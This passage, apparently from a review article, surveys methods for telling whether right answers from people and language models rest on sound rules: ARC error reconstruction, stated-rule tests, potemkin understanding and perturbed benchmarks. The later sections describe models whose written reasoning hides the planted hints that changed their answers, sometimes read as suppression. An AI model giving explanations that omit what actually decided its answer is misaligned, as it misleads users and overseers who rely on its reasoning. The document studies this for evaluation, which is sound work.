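The programs that reproduced errors tended to be shorter than the correct ones. Part of this difference comes from the search method, which can replace lines but not add them, and deletes any line that no longer affects the result, so LeGris and colleagues ran the same search on correct answers as a control. On the puzzles with programs written by people, the programs for human errors were 19.1% shorter than the originals, while the control programs were 5.2% shorter. For the language models, the programs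 for errors were 11.9% to 29.3% shorter than the control programs, with the largest difference for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort.

LeGris and colleagues conclude that people and models tend to adopt rules that are too simple. However, the control may not remove all of the method's bias. A program that gives the right answer can stay almost unchanged, but one that gives a wrong answer needs a change that may make other lines redundant. A better control would use errors of known complexity.

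Some programs fit only some of a puzzle's examples. In one puzzle, the solver must colour the least common shape red and the others blue. A program that reproduces the most frequent wrong answer colours the rightmost shape red instead. This rule gives the right result in the first two examples but not in the third, so anyone who used it on only the first two would appear to understand the puzzle.

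Such partial matches made up 20.9% of the human errors that the method explained. On 56 puzzles that people and all the models sometimes got wrong, the share ranged from 20.2% for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort to 40.0% for Qwen. Another 1.7% of the explained human errors came from programs that fitted every example but gave a different answer on the new grid. The examples arguably support these rules as strongly as the official ones.

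The programs for the other 77% of the explained human errors got none of the examples right. So many people are unlikely to have settled on a rule that contradicted everything they had seen. Some may have found the right rule but carried out only part of it on the new grid, in which case the program describes a mistake in execution, not a mistaken belief about the puzzle.

The researchers also trained classifiers to tell human errors from machine errors by comparing the changes to the programs. The classifiers ranked a human error and a machine error from the same puzzle correctly 65% to 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. They did better with GPT-OSS-120B at low and medium effort. For Qwen and for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, they were not reliably better than chance, but they also had far fewer such errors to learn from. Different puzzles were hard for people and for models, so similar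 programs don't mean people and models reason alike.

### From a wrong answer to a suspect right one

A program that reproduces an error may not be the rule that caused it. The method found a median of two programs, and up to twelve, for each distinct human error that it explained. LeGris and colleagues planted 148 known errors in correct programs. With enough changes allowed, the search reproduced all but one of the wrong grids, but it recovered the exact altered program only about two-thirds of the time. Real errors may be harder to recover, since 124 of the planted ones involved a single line.

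Some of the alternatives are different ways of writing the same rule. Others give different answers on other puzzles, so a new puzzle can tell them apart. For example, colouring the rightmost shape and colouring the shape nearest the top right corner often give the same result, but not if the rightmost shape is at the bottom.

About half of the errors matched no program. These may not all be slips, because the method is likely to miss wrong rules that are more complicated than the correct one.

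The search also starts from wrong answers, so it can't directly find a right answer reached by flawed reasoning. To find one, the tester has to use a recovered program to design a pair of new grids, like the paired subtraction questions. For the program that colours the rightmost shape red, the rightmost shape would be the least common in one grid but not in the other.

This works only if the model keeps to one rule, and the ARC results suggest that it often doesn't. Qwen tried each puzzle ten times. After filtering, its 575 wrong answers came from at most 145 puzzles but included 457 different grids. If it had repeated the same mistake whenever it failed a puzzle, there would have been no more than 145 different grids. A recovered program may therefore describe one attempt well but predict the next one poorly. One remedy is to put several new grids in the same prompt, so that the model is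 more likely to apply one rule to all of them.

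## Asking for the rule as well as the answer

Working backwards from wrong answers often leaves several candidate rules. A tester can instead ask the solver to give a reason or a rule along with each answer. This also works on right answers, so it is a more direct way to look for flawed reasoning behind them. However, the stated reason may have played no part in producing the answer.

### Marking the reason along with the answer

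In 1988 the science education researcher David Treagust described how to build what teachers now call two-tier tests. The pupil chooses an answer, then a reason for it from a second list. The wrong reasons come from misconceptions that pupils revealed in interviews and written explanations. The pupil gets the mark only if both choices are right.

For example, a chemistry question might ask about hydrogen fluoride, in which a hydrogen atom and a fluorine atom share a pair of electrons. Is the shared pair nearer the hydrogen, in the middle or nearer the fluorine? The right answer is nearer the fluorine, and the list of reasons could be:

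- Fluorine attracts the shared electrons more strongly.
- Fluorine is the larger atom.
- Atoms that share electrons share them equally.
- Hydrogen attracts electrons more strongly because it has only one.

A pupil who thinks larger atoms always pull harder will get the right answer and choose the second reason. The same belief gives a wrong answer for chlorine monofluoride, because chlorine is the larger atom but the electrons are nearer the fluorine.

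There are four possible outcomes:

| | Right reason | Wrong reason |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Probably understands | Possible flawed success |
| Wrong answer | Slip, or trouble applying the idea | Misconception or guess |

Asking for a reason also makes guessing less likely to succeed. A pupil who guesses has a one in three chance of getting the answer right, but only a one in twelve chance of getting both the answer and the reason right. Asking for a reason helps less when a pupil has memorised the answer "nearer the fluorine". Only the first two reasons fit that answer, so the pupil can guess between them and be right half the time.

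Language models can write their own reasons, as the pupils on Eedi did. They then get no hints from the list, but someone has to judge what they wrote.

### Stated rules for grid puzzles

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025; revised October 2026) tested models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 ARC-style puzzles built around 16 simple ideas, such as inside and outside. The puzzles come from 160 sets of examples, each with three test grids. The models had to give the output grid and a rule of at least one sentence that explained the examples. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles, compared with 73.0% for people.

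The researchers then sorted the rules into three groups. Intended rules capture the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind. Unintended rules fit all the examples but rely on some other pattern. Incorrect rules don't fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the solver has to return the middle colour in a row. The models received each colour as a number from 0 to 9. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the values that appear least often and returning the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. For a row like 2, 5, 7, this gives 5, which is also in the middle. For 5, 2, 7, it still gives 5, but the middle value is 2. Claude's rule fitted the puzzle's examples and gave the right output but ignored position, so the researchers classed it as unintended.

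These are the results for puzzles with a correct output, when the models could also run Python code:

| Solver | Puzzles solved | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

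Without Python, which is how o3 reached 77.1%, its share of unintended rules was 22.4% and its share of incorrect rules was 9.2%.

The paper reports unintended or incorrect rules at 27% for o3 and 7% for people. The 7% is probably too low, because it counts every unclear or missing human rule as acceptable. Leaving those out raises it to 9%. In the unlikely case that all of them were unintended or incorrect, it would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also saw pictures instead of numbers, and nobody has tested whether they would find numerical shortcuts if given numbers.

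### Whether an unintended rule is a flaw

The clearest flawed successes are right outputs with incorrect rules, since a rule that fails on the given examples can't justify an answer. These made up 6% to 9% of the models' right outputs, and 5% of people's once unclear rules are left out. The models were only slightly worse than people on this narrower measure, and most of the overall gap comes from unintended rules.

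Beger and colleagues stress that they do not consider unintended rules to be errors. A few examples can fit many rules, and nothing in the puzzle says which one the designers meant. However, the unintended rules didn't work very well. These counts for o3 come from working back from the published percentages:

| Type of rule | Right outputs | Wrong outputs | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 264 | 11 | 96% |
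| Unintended | 76 | 61 | 55% |
| Incorrect | 23 | 42 | 35% |

Part of this difference arises because the answer key follows the designers' rule. Puzzles that led o3 to an unintended rule may also have been harder. Still, most of those 76 right outputs are flawed successes if the task is to find the rule the designers meant, because a procedure that succeeds 55% of the time is not sound. This would not apply if the task were only to find some rule that fits the examples.

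Some unintended rules are harder to defend than others. In one puzzle about objects above and below each other, o3's rule depended on which colour had the larger number. The numbers are arbitrary labels, so the rule would break if someone relabelled the colours. In another puzzle, the only plausible outputs were a line along the top or one down the right-hand side. o3's rule ignored the feature that decides between them, so it would be right about half the time by luck.

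The researchers replaced the ten digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "&" and "@" to see whether models depend on the numbers. GPT-5.2's average accuracy over two runs fell from 79% to 65%. They infer that training had fitted the model too closely to the usual format. But rows of punctuation may also be harder for a model to read, so we can't tell from the drop how many of the original right answers relied on numerical patterns.

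### Right rules with wrong answers

When the models saw pictures, they often showed the opposite mismatch, stating the right rule but giving a wrong answer. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but solved only 29.2%. Gemini stated it for 23.5% and solved 5.8%. The models often misread the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. A tester who checked only the answers would have underestimated how many rules the models had found.

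A model can also reason correctly but give the wrong answer on text problems. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* tested models on logic problems that gave unfamiliar names to operators such as "and" and "or". Claude Sonnet 4 gave 31 wrong answers on problems with seven nested steps, and its written reasoning was correct in all 31 cases.

A figure that combines right answers backed by flawed reasoning with wrong answers backed by good reasoning is therefore hard to use. In *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICLR, one model attempted the 160 ConceptARC tasks three times and another judged whether its written reasoning showed that it understood them. The judge's verdict didn't match the correctness of the answer in 38% of the 480 attempts, but the paper's abstract doesn't separate the two kinds of mismatch. Right answers with flawed reasoning could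 make up anywhere from almost none to 38% of attempts, even before allowing for the judge's mistakes.

### Why a matching rule may not be the cause

Beger and colleagues tested the stated rules by checking whether each one described the grid the model produced, correct or not. With text input, the rule matched the grid in 98.1% of cases for o3, 94.5% for Gemini and 92.4% for Claude. The researchers conclude that the rules are reasonable proxies for the models' reasoning.

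The check does rule out some possibilities. If a model had written rules without regard to its outputs, many more of the rules would have failed to match. But a match doesn't prove that the rule caused the output, for two reasons.

Different rules can give the same grid. A model that returned 5 for the row 2, 5, 7 might have taken the middle value or the second smallest, since either rule gives that answer.

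The other is that a model can work out the grid first and then write a rule to describe it. The response format put the rule before the grid, but the models reasoned before writing either. A rule invented afterwards would match the grid just as well as a rule that had produced it, so the match rate can't separate the two cases. Experiments that plant a misleading cue are better suited to catching unfaithful explanations.

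The rules also varied between attempts. The researchers ran o3 three times on 48 of the puzzles, without Python. Its three outputs were all right or all wrong on 81% of these puzzles, but its three rules fell into the same group on only 54%. Some of this variation comes from the marking, since pairs of human markers agreed on the group for 85% of rules. But two of o3's rules for the same puzzle fell into the same group only 68% of the time, so the model probably found different rules on different attempts.

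### Ten test grids for each rule

A tester can learn more by checking whether the model succeeds on other grids that follow the same rule. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates new puzzles around the same 16 ideas. They used it to make 1,600 tasks, each with three examples and ten test grids. They reviewed every task by hand but did not ask models to state the rules.

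The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids on 93.2% of the tasks, but all ten on only 23.2%. If the model had either found the right rule for a task or failed completely, those last two figures would have been equal.

The same numbers show that one correct grid is weak evidence that the model can solve the whole task. The model got an average of 6.35 grids out of ten right per task, and 2.32 of those came from tasks it solved fully. So about 63% of the correct grids came from tasks on which the model got at least one other grid wrong.

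A model that gets only some of the ten grids right did not necessarily reach those right answers through a wrong rule. A model that has the right rule but makes a mistake on 10% of grids will get all ten right only 35% of the time. The model may also have found the right rule on some attempts and a wrong one on others. Someone would need to read the model's rules, or check whether its wrong grids fit a single wrong rule, to tell these cases apart.

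Most of the failures are probably not due to unsolvable puzzles, because for 68.9% of the tasks, each of the ten grids was solved by at least one model. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small specialised model on the tasks. It solved all ten grids on 2% of the tasks when it had three examples of each rule, and on 58.3% when it had 24. Three examples may be too few to identify the rule, at least for a model that learns the puzzles from scratch.

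### Defining a concept without being able to use it

Another way to test understanding is to ask a model to define a concept and then apply it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* to question whether tests written for people work on models. The name comes from Potemkin villages, fake settlements said to have been built to impress visitors.

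The argument starts from the fact that people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake. But a model might misunderstand haikus in a way no person does, and the same questions might not expose it.

To make this precise, let x be any statement or example related to a concept. A solver's interpretation f gives f(x) = 1 if the solver treats x as valid and 0 if not. The correct interpretation is f\*, and H is the set of all interpretations that people have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions for which

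if f is in H, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

In other words, only a person who fully understands the concept can answer every keystone question correctly. A model has potemkin understanding if

f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f\*

Suppose people used only two wrong rules for subtraction: taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and borrowing without reducing the next column. Then 82 − 45 would be a keystone set on its own, because both rules give the wrong answer. A model that subtracted correctly except when the top number ended in 0 would pass this test but get 80 − 45 wrong.

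The paper shows that a keystone test is valid for models if they have the same set of possible interpretations as people. A weaker condition is enough, namely that no model has a wrong interpretation that passes the keystone questions. The test would still work if models made mistakes that no person makes, as long as those mistakes led to wrong answers on the keystone questions.

Evidence on whether models misunderstand things as people do is mixed. Models choose the same wrong options as students more often than chance, but far from always. LeGris and colleagues found that, besides oversimplifying, both people and models tend to link unrelated features of a puzzle. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on 258 psychology experiments, found that how closely a model's responses resemble people's can differ greatly, even between experiments from the same paper. These findings don't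 establish that models and people interpret problems the same way, so a model's success on a human test needs further evidence before it counts as understanding.

### How often the models failed

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, zero-sum games and the sunk cost fallacy. They treated a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked them to use the concepts they had defined correctly in three ways:

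| Task | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 27.5% |
| Write an example that meets certain conditions | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it does or doesn't fit | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

The paper gives the first rate as 55% because it doubles the figure so that random guessing scores 100%. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that doubling makes the failures look more common. That is fair for the first rate, but the critique also halves the other two, which the researchers hadn't doubled, and so reports 20% where the true figure is 40%.

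### What a failed use shows

Under the formal definition, a single wrong answer means that f ≠ f\*, even though a person who understands haikus may still miscount a syllable. If people who understood a concept slipped on 5% of questions, 40% of them would make at least one mistake in ten questions. Slips at that rate wouldn't explain error rates of 27.5% to 40% per question, but harder tasks produce more slips.

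Some of the tasks were hard for reasons unrelated to the concept. One was to write a game with exactly a given number of Pareto optimal outcomes, which can't be improved for one player without hurting the other, sometimes with the added requirement that every payoff be different. A model could know what Pareto optimality means and still fail to find numbers that work. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed all of the game theory tasks that involved writing an example, but only 18% of the equivalent psychology tasks. Other tasks had debatable answers. For the psychology questions, the models had to say whether Reddit posters showed particular biases, and the answer key was the majority view of three psychologists.

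The weakest part of the design is that it uses a single definition as the whole keystone. As the LessWrong critique points out, students can memorise a definition without being able to apply it. If people do this too, a correct definition is not a keystone in the paper's own sense, and a model that gives one and then fails to apply it is not behaving very differently from a person. Mancoridis and colleagues added correctly classified examples to the keystone and found only modest improvement on ten further questions. This makes memorised definitions a less complete explanation of the failures, but it doesn't show that people who passed the larger keystone would do better.

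To show that the models' misunderstandings were unlike human ones, the researchers would have needed to give people the same tasks. Instead, they offer selected examples of mistakes they think no one who understood the concept would make. The critique's author also wanted a human comparison, but guessed that people would fail less than 20–30% of the time. The study therefore gives good evidence that a correct definition from these models was a poor guide to whether they could use the concept, but much weaker evidence that they misunderstood concepts in ways people don't.

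### Models that disagree with themselves

A model might fail because it has a consistent but wrong idea of a concept, or because it has no consistent idea at all. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had models write examples and non-examples of each concept, then classify them in a separate conversation. The classifications contradicted the original labels in 11% of cases on average. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but only about 2% for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering.

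Such disagreements don't fit the formal framework well, because a model whose judgments change has no fixed f. The low disagreement rates for o3-mini and R1 don't show that they understood the concepts, because a model that consistently applied a wrong rule would never disagree with itself. R1 misclassified about 24% of the researchers' examples after defining the concept correctly. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) proposes a wider set of tests that compare a model's use of a concept when writing and when judging.

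In a further test, models wrote and answered their own questions on topics where they had answered a benchmark question correctly, then graded the answers. They also graded answers in which they had been told to include an error. In 31% of cases, a model marked an ordinary answer wrong or a deliberately flawed one right. The paper calls this a lower bound on potemkin understanding, since either the answer or the grade must be wrong. But a model might also have written an ambiguous question or failed to include a real error, and either mistake could be a slip rather than a failure to understand.

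### The same test on newer models

The seven models are now well behind the best ones. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied the idea to five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 400 public ARC puzzles. Besides solving each puzzle in the usual way, a model had to use its rule in five ways:

- write a program that carries it out
- decide which of five pairs of grids follow it
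- make a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work out an input grid from an output grid

The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five of the other tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles written for the study, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

Requiring a model to pass all five tests makes these gaps look larger than they would if each test counted separately. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only 59% of the time. Chance also affected which puzzles a model passed. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were passed in both runs. Working backwards from an output may be harder than applying the rule. The researchers did not measure how well people do on the five tests.

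Memorization could also explain some of the difference. The 400 puzzles are public, and developers have reportedly trained some models on them. A model that remembers an output grid gets the usual question right without needing the rule, but memory helps less with newly generated grids.

The most useful result is that models that had written a correct program still frequently contradicted it on the other tests. The researchers checked each program on about 300 pairs of grids, so passing is much stronger evidence of knowing the rule than reciting a definition is. Each test took place in a new conversation, so the model may have worked out a different rule the second time. A tester could check this by putting the model's program in the prompt and asking it to judge the same pairs of grids again. If the contradictions disappeared, the model had probably worked out a different rule in the new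 conversation, and if they remained, it had trouble applying a rule that it could state correctly.

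## Changing the problem and planting cues

A model's explanation may not describe the rule it used, so a tester can also check for a suspected wrong rule by changing the question so that the rule gives a wrong answer. The new question should be just as easy for a solver with a sound procedure. Otherwise, the model may fail only because the new question is harder.

Changing 85 − 42 to 82 − 45 meets the first requirement but not the second, because the new question needs borrowing and even a pupil who borrows correctly is more likely to slip. The question that some pupils on Eedi solved by subtracting 3 is easier to alter fairly:

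| Question | Correct answer | "Subtract 3 from the top number" |
|---|---|---|
| A/10 = 9/15 | 6 | 6 |
| A/15 = 12/20 | 9 | 9 |
| A/10 = 12/15 | 8 | 9 |

All three questions take about the same work. A solver who only remembers the answer to the first should fail the other two, while one who subtracts 3 should fail only the third.

### How large a drop to expect

Models don't always give the same answer twice, so some failures on altered questions would have happened anyway. To account for this, the tester takes the questions the model solved the first time and asks each one twice more in new conversations, once unchanged and once altered. Suppose the model first solved 200 questions, then got 95% right when they were unchanged and 80% right when they were altered. It failed 40 altered questions, but about 10 of those failures would be expected even without the alteration.

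Let w be the share of the first right answers that came from a wrong rule. Assume that the rule always works on the original and never on the variant, and that the other items have the same success rate q on both. Then

repeat rate = w + (1 − w)q

variant rate = (1 − w)q

The difference between the two rates is w, here 0.15. If the model slips as often when it follows the wrong rule as when it reasons soundly, the repeat rate is q, and w is 1 − 0.80/0.95, or 0.16. With 200 items, sampling error is about 6 percentage points either way.

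This comparison misses lucky guesses. A model that guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time on both the repeat and the variant, so guessing lowers both rates without creating a gap between them. A low repeat rate is a better sign of guessing, though slips also cause one.

Harder variants create a gap even when the model isn't using a wrong rule. If a sound solver would get only 88% of the variants right, the estimate of w falls from 0.16 to 1 − 0.80/0.88, or 0.09. A tester can measure that 88% with new questions on which the suspected rule still gives the right answer, like the one in the second row of the table.

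### New numbers and irrelevant details

In the best-known test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K word problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They kept the numbers close to the original ranges so that the arithmetic would not get much harder. Of 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new ones. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and larger for several small models, such as Gemma2-9B. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

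Mirzadeh and colleagues also stress how much scores varied between the 50 sets of questions. The best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. But a solver with an independent 80% chance of answering each question correctly would show a gap of about 18 points across 50 sets of 100 questions, so slips in a sound procedure could produce that much variation. The fall in average scores is better evidence, and the researchers suggest contamination as one explanation for it.

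Their second test added a detail that seems relevant but isn't. For example, the earlier problem of three books at $12 each with $5 off might also say that each book cost $2 less last year. The correct arithmetic and the answer, $31, stay the same. But a solver who uses every number in the question, which works on most school word problems, will now get it wrong. Scores fell by up to 65%, even when the prompt included worked examples with similar distractions.

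Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise that the models were replicating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. A drop that large suggests that many of the original right answers depended on a habit of using everything in the question. Ambiguity can also cause a drop. If a problem about counting apples mentions that five are small, a reader might reasonably suspect that those don't count. A tester should check that people who can solve the original problem agree on the answer to the altered version.

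### When the old method stops working

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, made two variants of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH. The simple variant has a new answer but the same method works. The hard variant changes few words, but the original method no longer applies. These are the scores for four of the 18 models they tested:

| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
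|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from ten around a table, and the task is to find the probability that they are sitting in a row. There are 120 ways to choose three people and ten of them are rows, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three people give presentations in a set order, and the first and third presenters must each sit next to the second. The three must still sit in a row, but now the second presenter must be in the middle. This is true of a third of the rows, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12. It was right in ten of 20 attempts and made this mistake in about three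 of the other ten.

Huang and colleagues read 20 errors by each of two models, all on hard variants of problems that the model could solve in an easier form. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorised techniques or assumptions. For o1-mini, that is about 8% of all the problems, a rough estimate given the small sample. The hard variants are designed to need more advanced mathematics, as *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes, and the rest of the drop came from slips, missed cases and gaps in knowledge.

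Even an error from memory on the hard variant doesn't make the original answer a flawed success, because counting the rows of three is a sound way to get 1/12. A model that then gives 1/12 for the new question has failed to notice the change, which is a different weakness from subtracting 3. Memory of a famous original can also cause errors on the variant, as it can for a person who reads a familiar riddle too quickly. A tester can avoid this by writing both questions from scratch.

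The simple variants are better at exposing recall. MATH has a training part and a test part. MetaMath-13B scored 32.3% on originals from the training part and 7.3% on their simple variants. On the test part, it scored 5.2% on originals and 7.8% on simple variants. Its score fell only on the part it had probably seen, so most of its right answers there were probably recalled or relied on solutions fitted to those exact numbers. The stronger models' scores fell slightly or not at all.

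None of these models is current, and neither study compared variants with repeats of the unchanged problems. Beger and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on grid puzzles with symbols in place of digits, but those variants may also have been harder.

### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

Changing a question within one type of task may not be enough to expose flawed reasoning, because a procedure can work throughout that type and fail on closely related tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly on new data, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is perfect).

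The simulation used Newton's laws, under which the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To see whether the network had found anything like this, the researchers trained it a little further to predict the forces. A network that was already tracking masses, positions and velocities should learn this from few examples. For our own solar system they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the predictions for the rest were poor.

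They then trained it to predict the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none like Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law for every sample.

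The five formulas are weaker evidence than they look. A formula search always returns a formula, but if the predictions are poor, it may be fitting noise, so the network may not contain five laws, or any law. The comparison was also uneven, because the transformer received only positions while the comparison model also had the masses. When the sun is far heavier than its planets, a planet's mass hardly affects its path, but the force on the planet is proportional to that mass. Even a physicist who knew Newton's law could hardly have worked out the forces in a new solar system from positions alone.

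A broader test had the network learn 100 artificial quantities calculated from each system's true state. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. Masses were part of these states too, but so were positions and velocities, which the network could in principle have worked out.

A network that predicts orbits accurately without using gravity may still be using a sound method. In the 17th century, Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses and could predict them very precisely, before Newton explained why they have that shape. A method based on the shapes of orbits may be sound if the only question is where a planet will be next week, but it is unsound for questions about anything that follows from gravity, such as the force on the planet. The tester can't tell from the 0.9999 which of these broader questions the network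 could answer.

The board game Othello gives a cleaner example, because the moves so far determine the board. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict moves, and the networks' top predictions were legal about 90% of the time or more. When the researchers trained such a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the legal moves on its wrong board frequently matched those on the real one. The network had kept enough information to predict legal moves. Asking which colour had more pieces was a better test of whether it had tracked the board.

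### Planting a cue

Altered questions show that a procedure fails somewhere, but they don't necessarily show what it relied on. To test for a particular influence, a tester can add it as a cue. The model first answers the question without the cue. The tester then adds the cue, such as a note that a professor favours option B, and sees whether the answer changes to B. If it does, the tester checks whether the written reasoning mentions the note. The reasoning is unfaithful if it presents the answer as the result of a calculation when the note caused the change.

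This test also needs a control that repeats the question without the cue. If 15% of answers switch to B with the cue and 3% switch to B without it, about a fifth of the switches seen with the cue had nothing to do with it, and an accurate explanation of those answers would not need to mention it.

Turpin and colleagues made the method well known in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they showed that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert changed models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions to test reasoning models, which are trained to write out long working before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

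Young repeated the design with 12 open-weight models. When a hint influenced an answer, the rate at which models acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models also acknowledged hints more often when the user suggested an answer (53.9%) than when the hint appealed to consistency (35.5%).

The 41,832 runs exactly match 12 models answering 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints. That leaves no repeat runs of the same prompt, so Young can't say how many of the 10,276 influenced answers would have changed anyway. He used settings that reduce randomness, which should keep that number down. His rates also depend on how the reasoning is judged. Three automatic methods of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and on some hints from users they agreed little more often than they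 would by chance.

Where the tester looks makes an even larger difference. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working but in only 28.6% of the answers they presented. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the influence and suppress it. But the answer may be a shorter summary, and a keyword search can't distinguish "the note says B, so B" from a passing mention. Either way, a tester who sees only the presented answer will miss most of these references. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw working.

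### Hints that lead to the right answer

To produce flawed successes on purpose, the tester points the cue at the correct option on questions the model otherwise gets wrong. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B. Without a hint, the model wrongly answered E to an algebra question. With a hint towards the correct answer, B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the hint, so a reader could not tell from the text that the hint had influenced the answer.

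Models may be especially unlikely to acknowledge hints that point to the right answer. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The experiment tested only one model on 445 puzzles. If the result holds more widely, reading a model's working is least likely to reveal a cue when the cue has produced a right answer.

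A hint may, however, lead the model to a derivation that justifies the answer. To check for this, the tester can move the same hint to a wrong option. If the model writes an equally confident derivation of that option, the hint, not the derivation, is deciding the answer. If the model rejects the wrong hint, its derivation of the right answer is more credible.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* used pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Models sometimes argued plausibly for yes both times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 16.3% of pairs unfaithfully, ChatGPT-4o 7.0% and DeepSeek-R1 5.3%. When X and Y differ in size, one of two yes answers must be right, but that answer probably came more from a preference for yes than from the argument given. A tester who reads only one of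 the two answers can't distinguish this from an honest mistake, according to an earlier description of the same work.

### Leaving something out and making something up

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A model's computation involves so many interacting influences that any account of it in ordinary sentences must leave most of them out. They found that much of the reasoning that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half of it for some models. Models also mentioned the hint much more often when they had room to write more.

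The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* adds that nobody expects a person's explanation of a decision to list everything that influenced it. This is a fair reason not to treat every omission as deception, but it is a weaker defense when the omitted influence decided the answer. If a model would have chosen E without the note and chose B with it, an explanation of B that leaves out the note omits the one fact a tester needs. Lack of space also doesn't explain Anthropic's results very well, since reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer.

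### Right and wrong answers need separate tests

Most studies of faithfulness pool right and wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues separated them, using 1,303 solutions by four models from FaithCoT-Bench, a benchmark in which people labelled each solution as faithful or not:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 682 | 107 (14%) |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 (45%) |

Unfaithful reasoning was much more common in solutions with wrong answers, so a detector can score well overall just by identifying answers that are probably wrong. Flagging a solution as unfaithful whenever its answer was wrong gave an AUC of 0.70. An AI judge given the question and solution, but not the correct answer, reached 0.78.

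The judge did better on the right answers alone, scoring 0.83, even though it couldn't use a wrong answer as a clue. On the wrong answers alone, it scored only 0.68. This is encouraging for detecting flawed reasoning behind right answers, but the judge would still make many errors. If its scores followed normal curves with equal spread, a cut-off that flagged 10% of the faithful right answers would catch about 53% of the unfaithful ones. Out of these 789 right answers, it would flag about 56 unfaithful solutions and 68 faithful ones.

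A more mechanical measure pointed the wrong way. It removes each written step in turn and records how much the probability of the final answer changes:

score = average of |P(answer with all steps) − P(answer without step i)|

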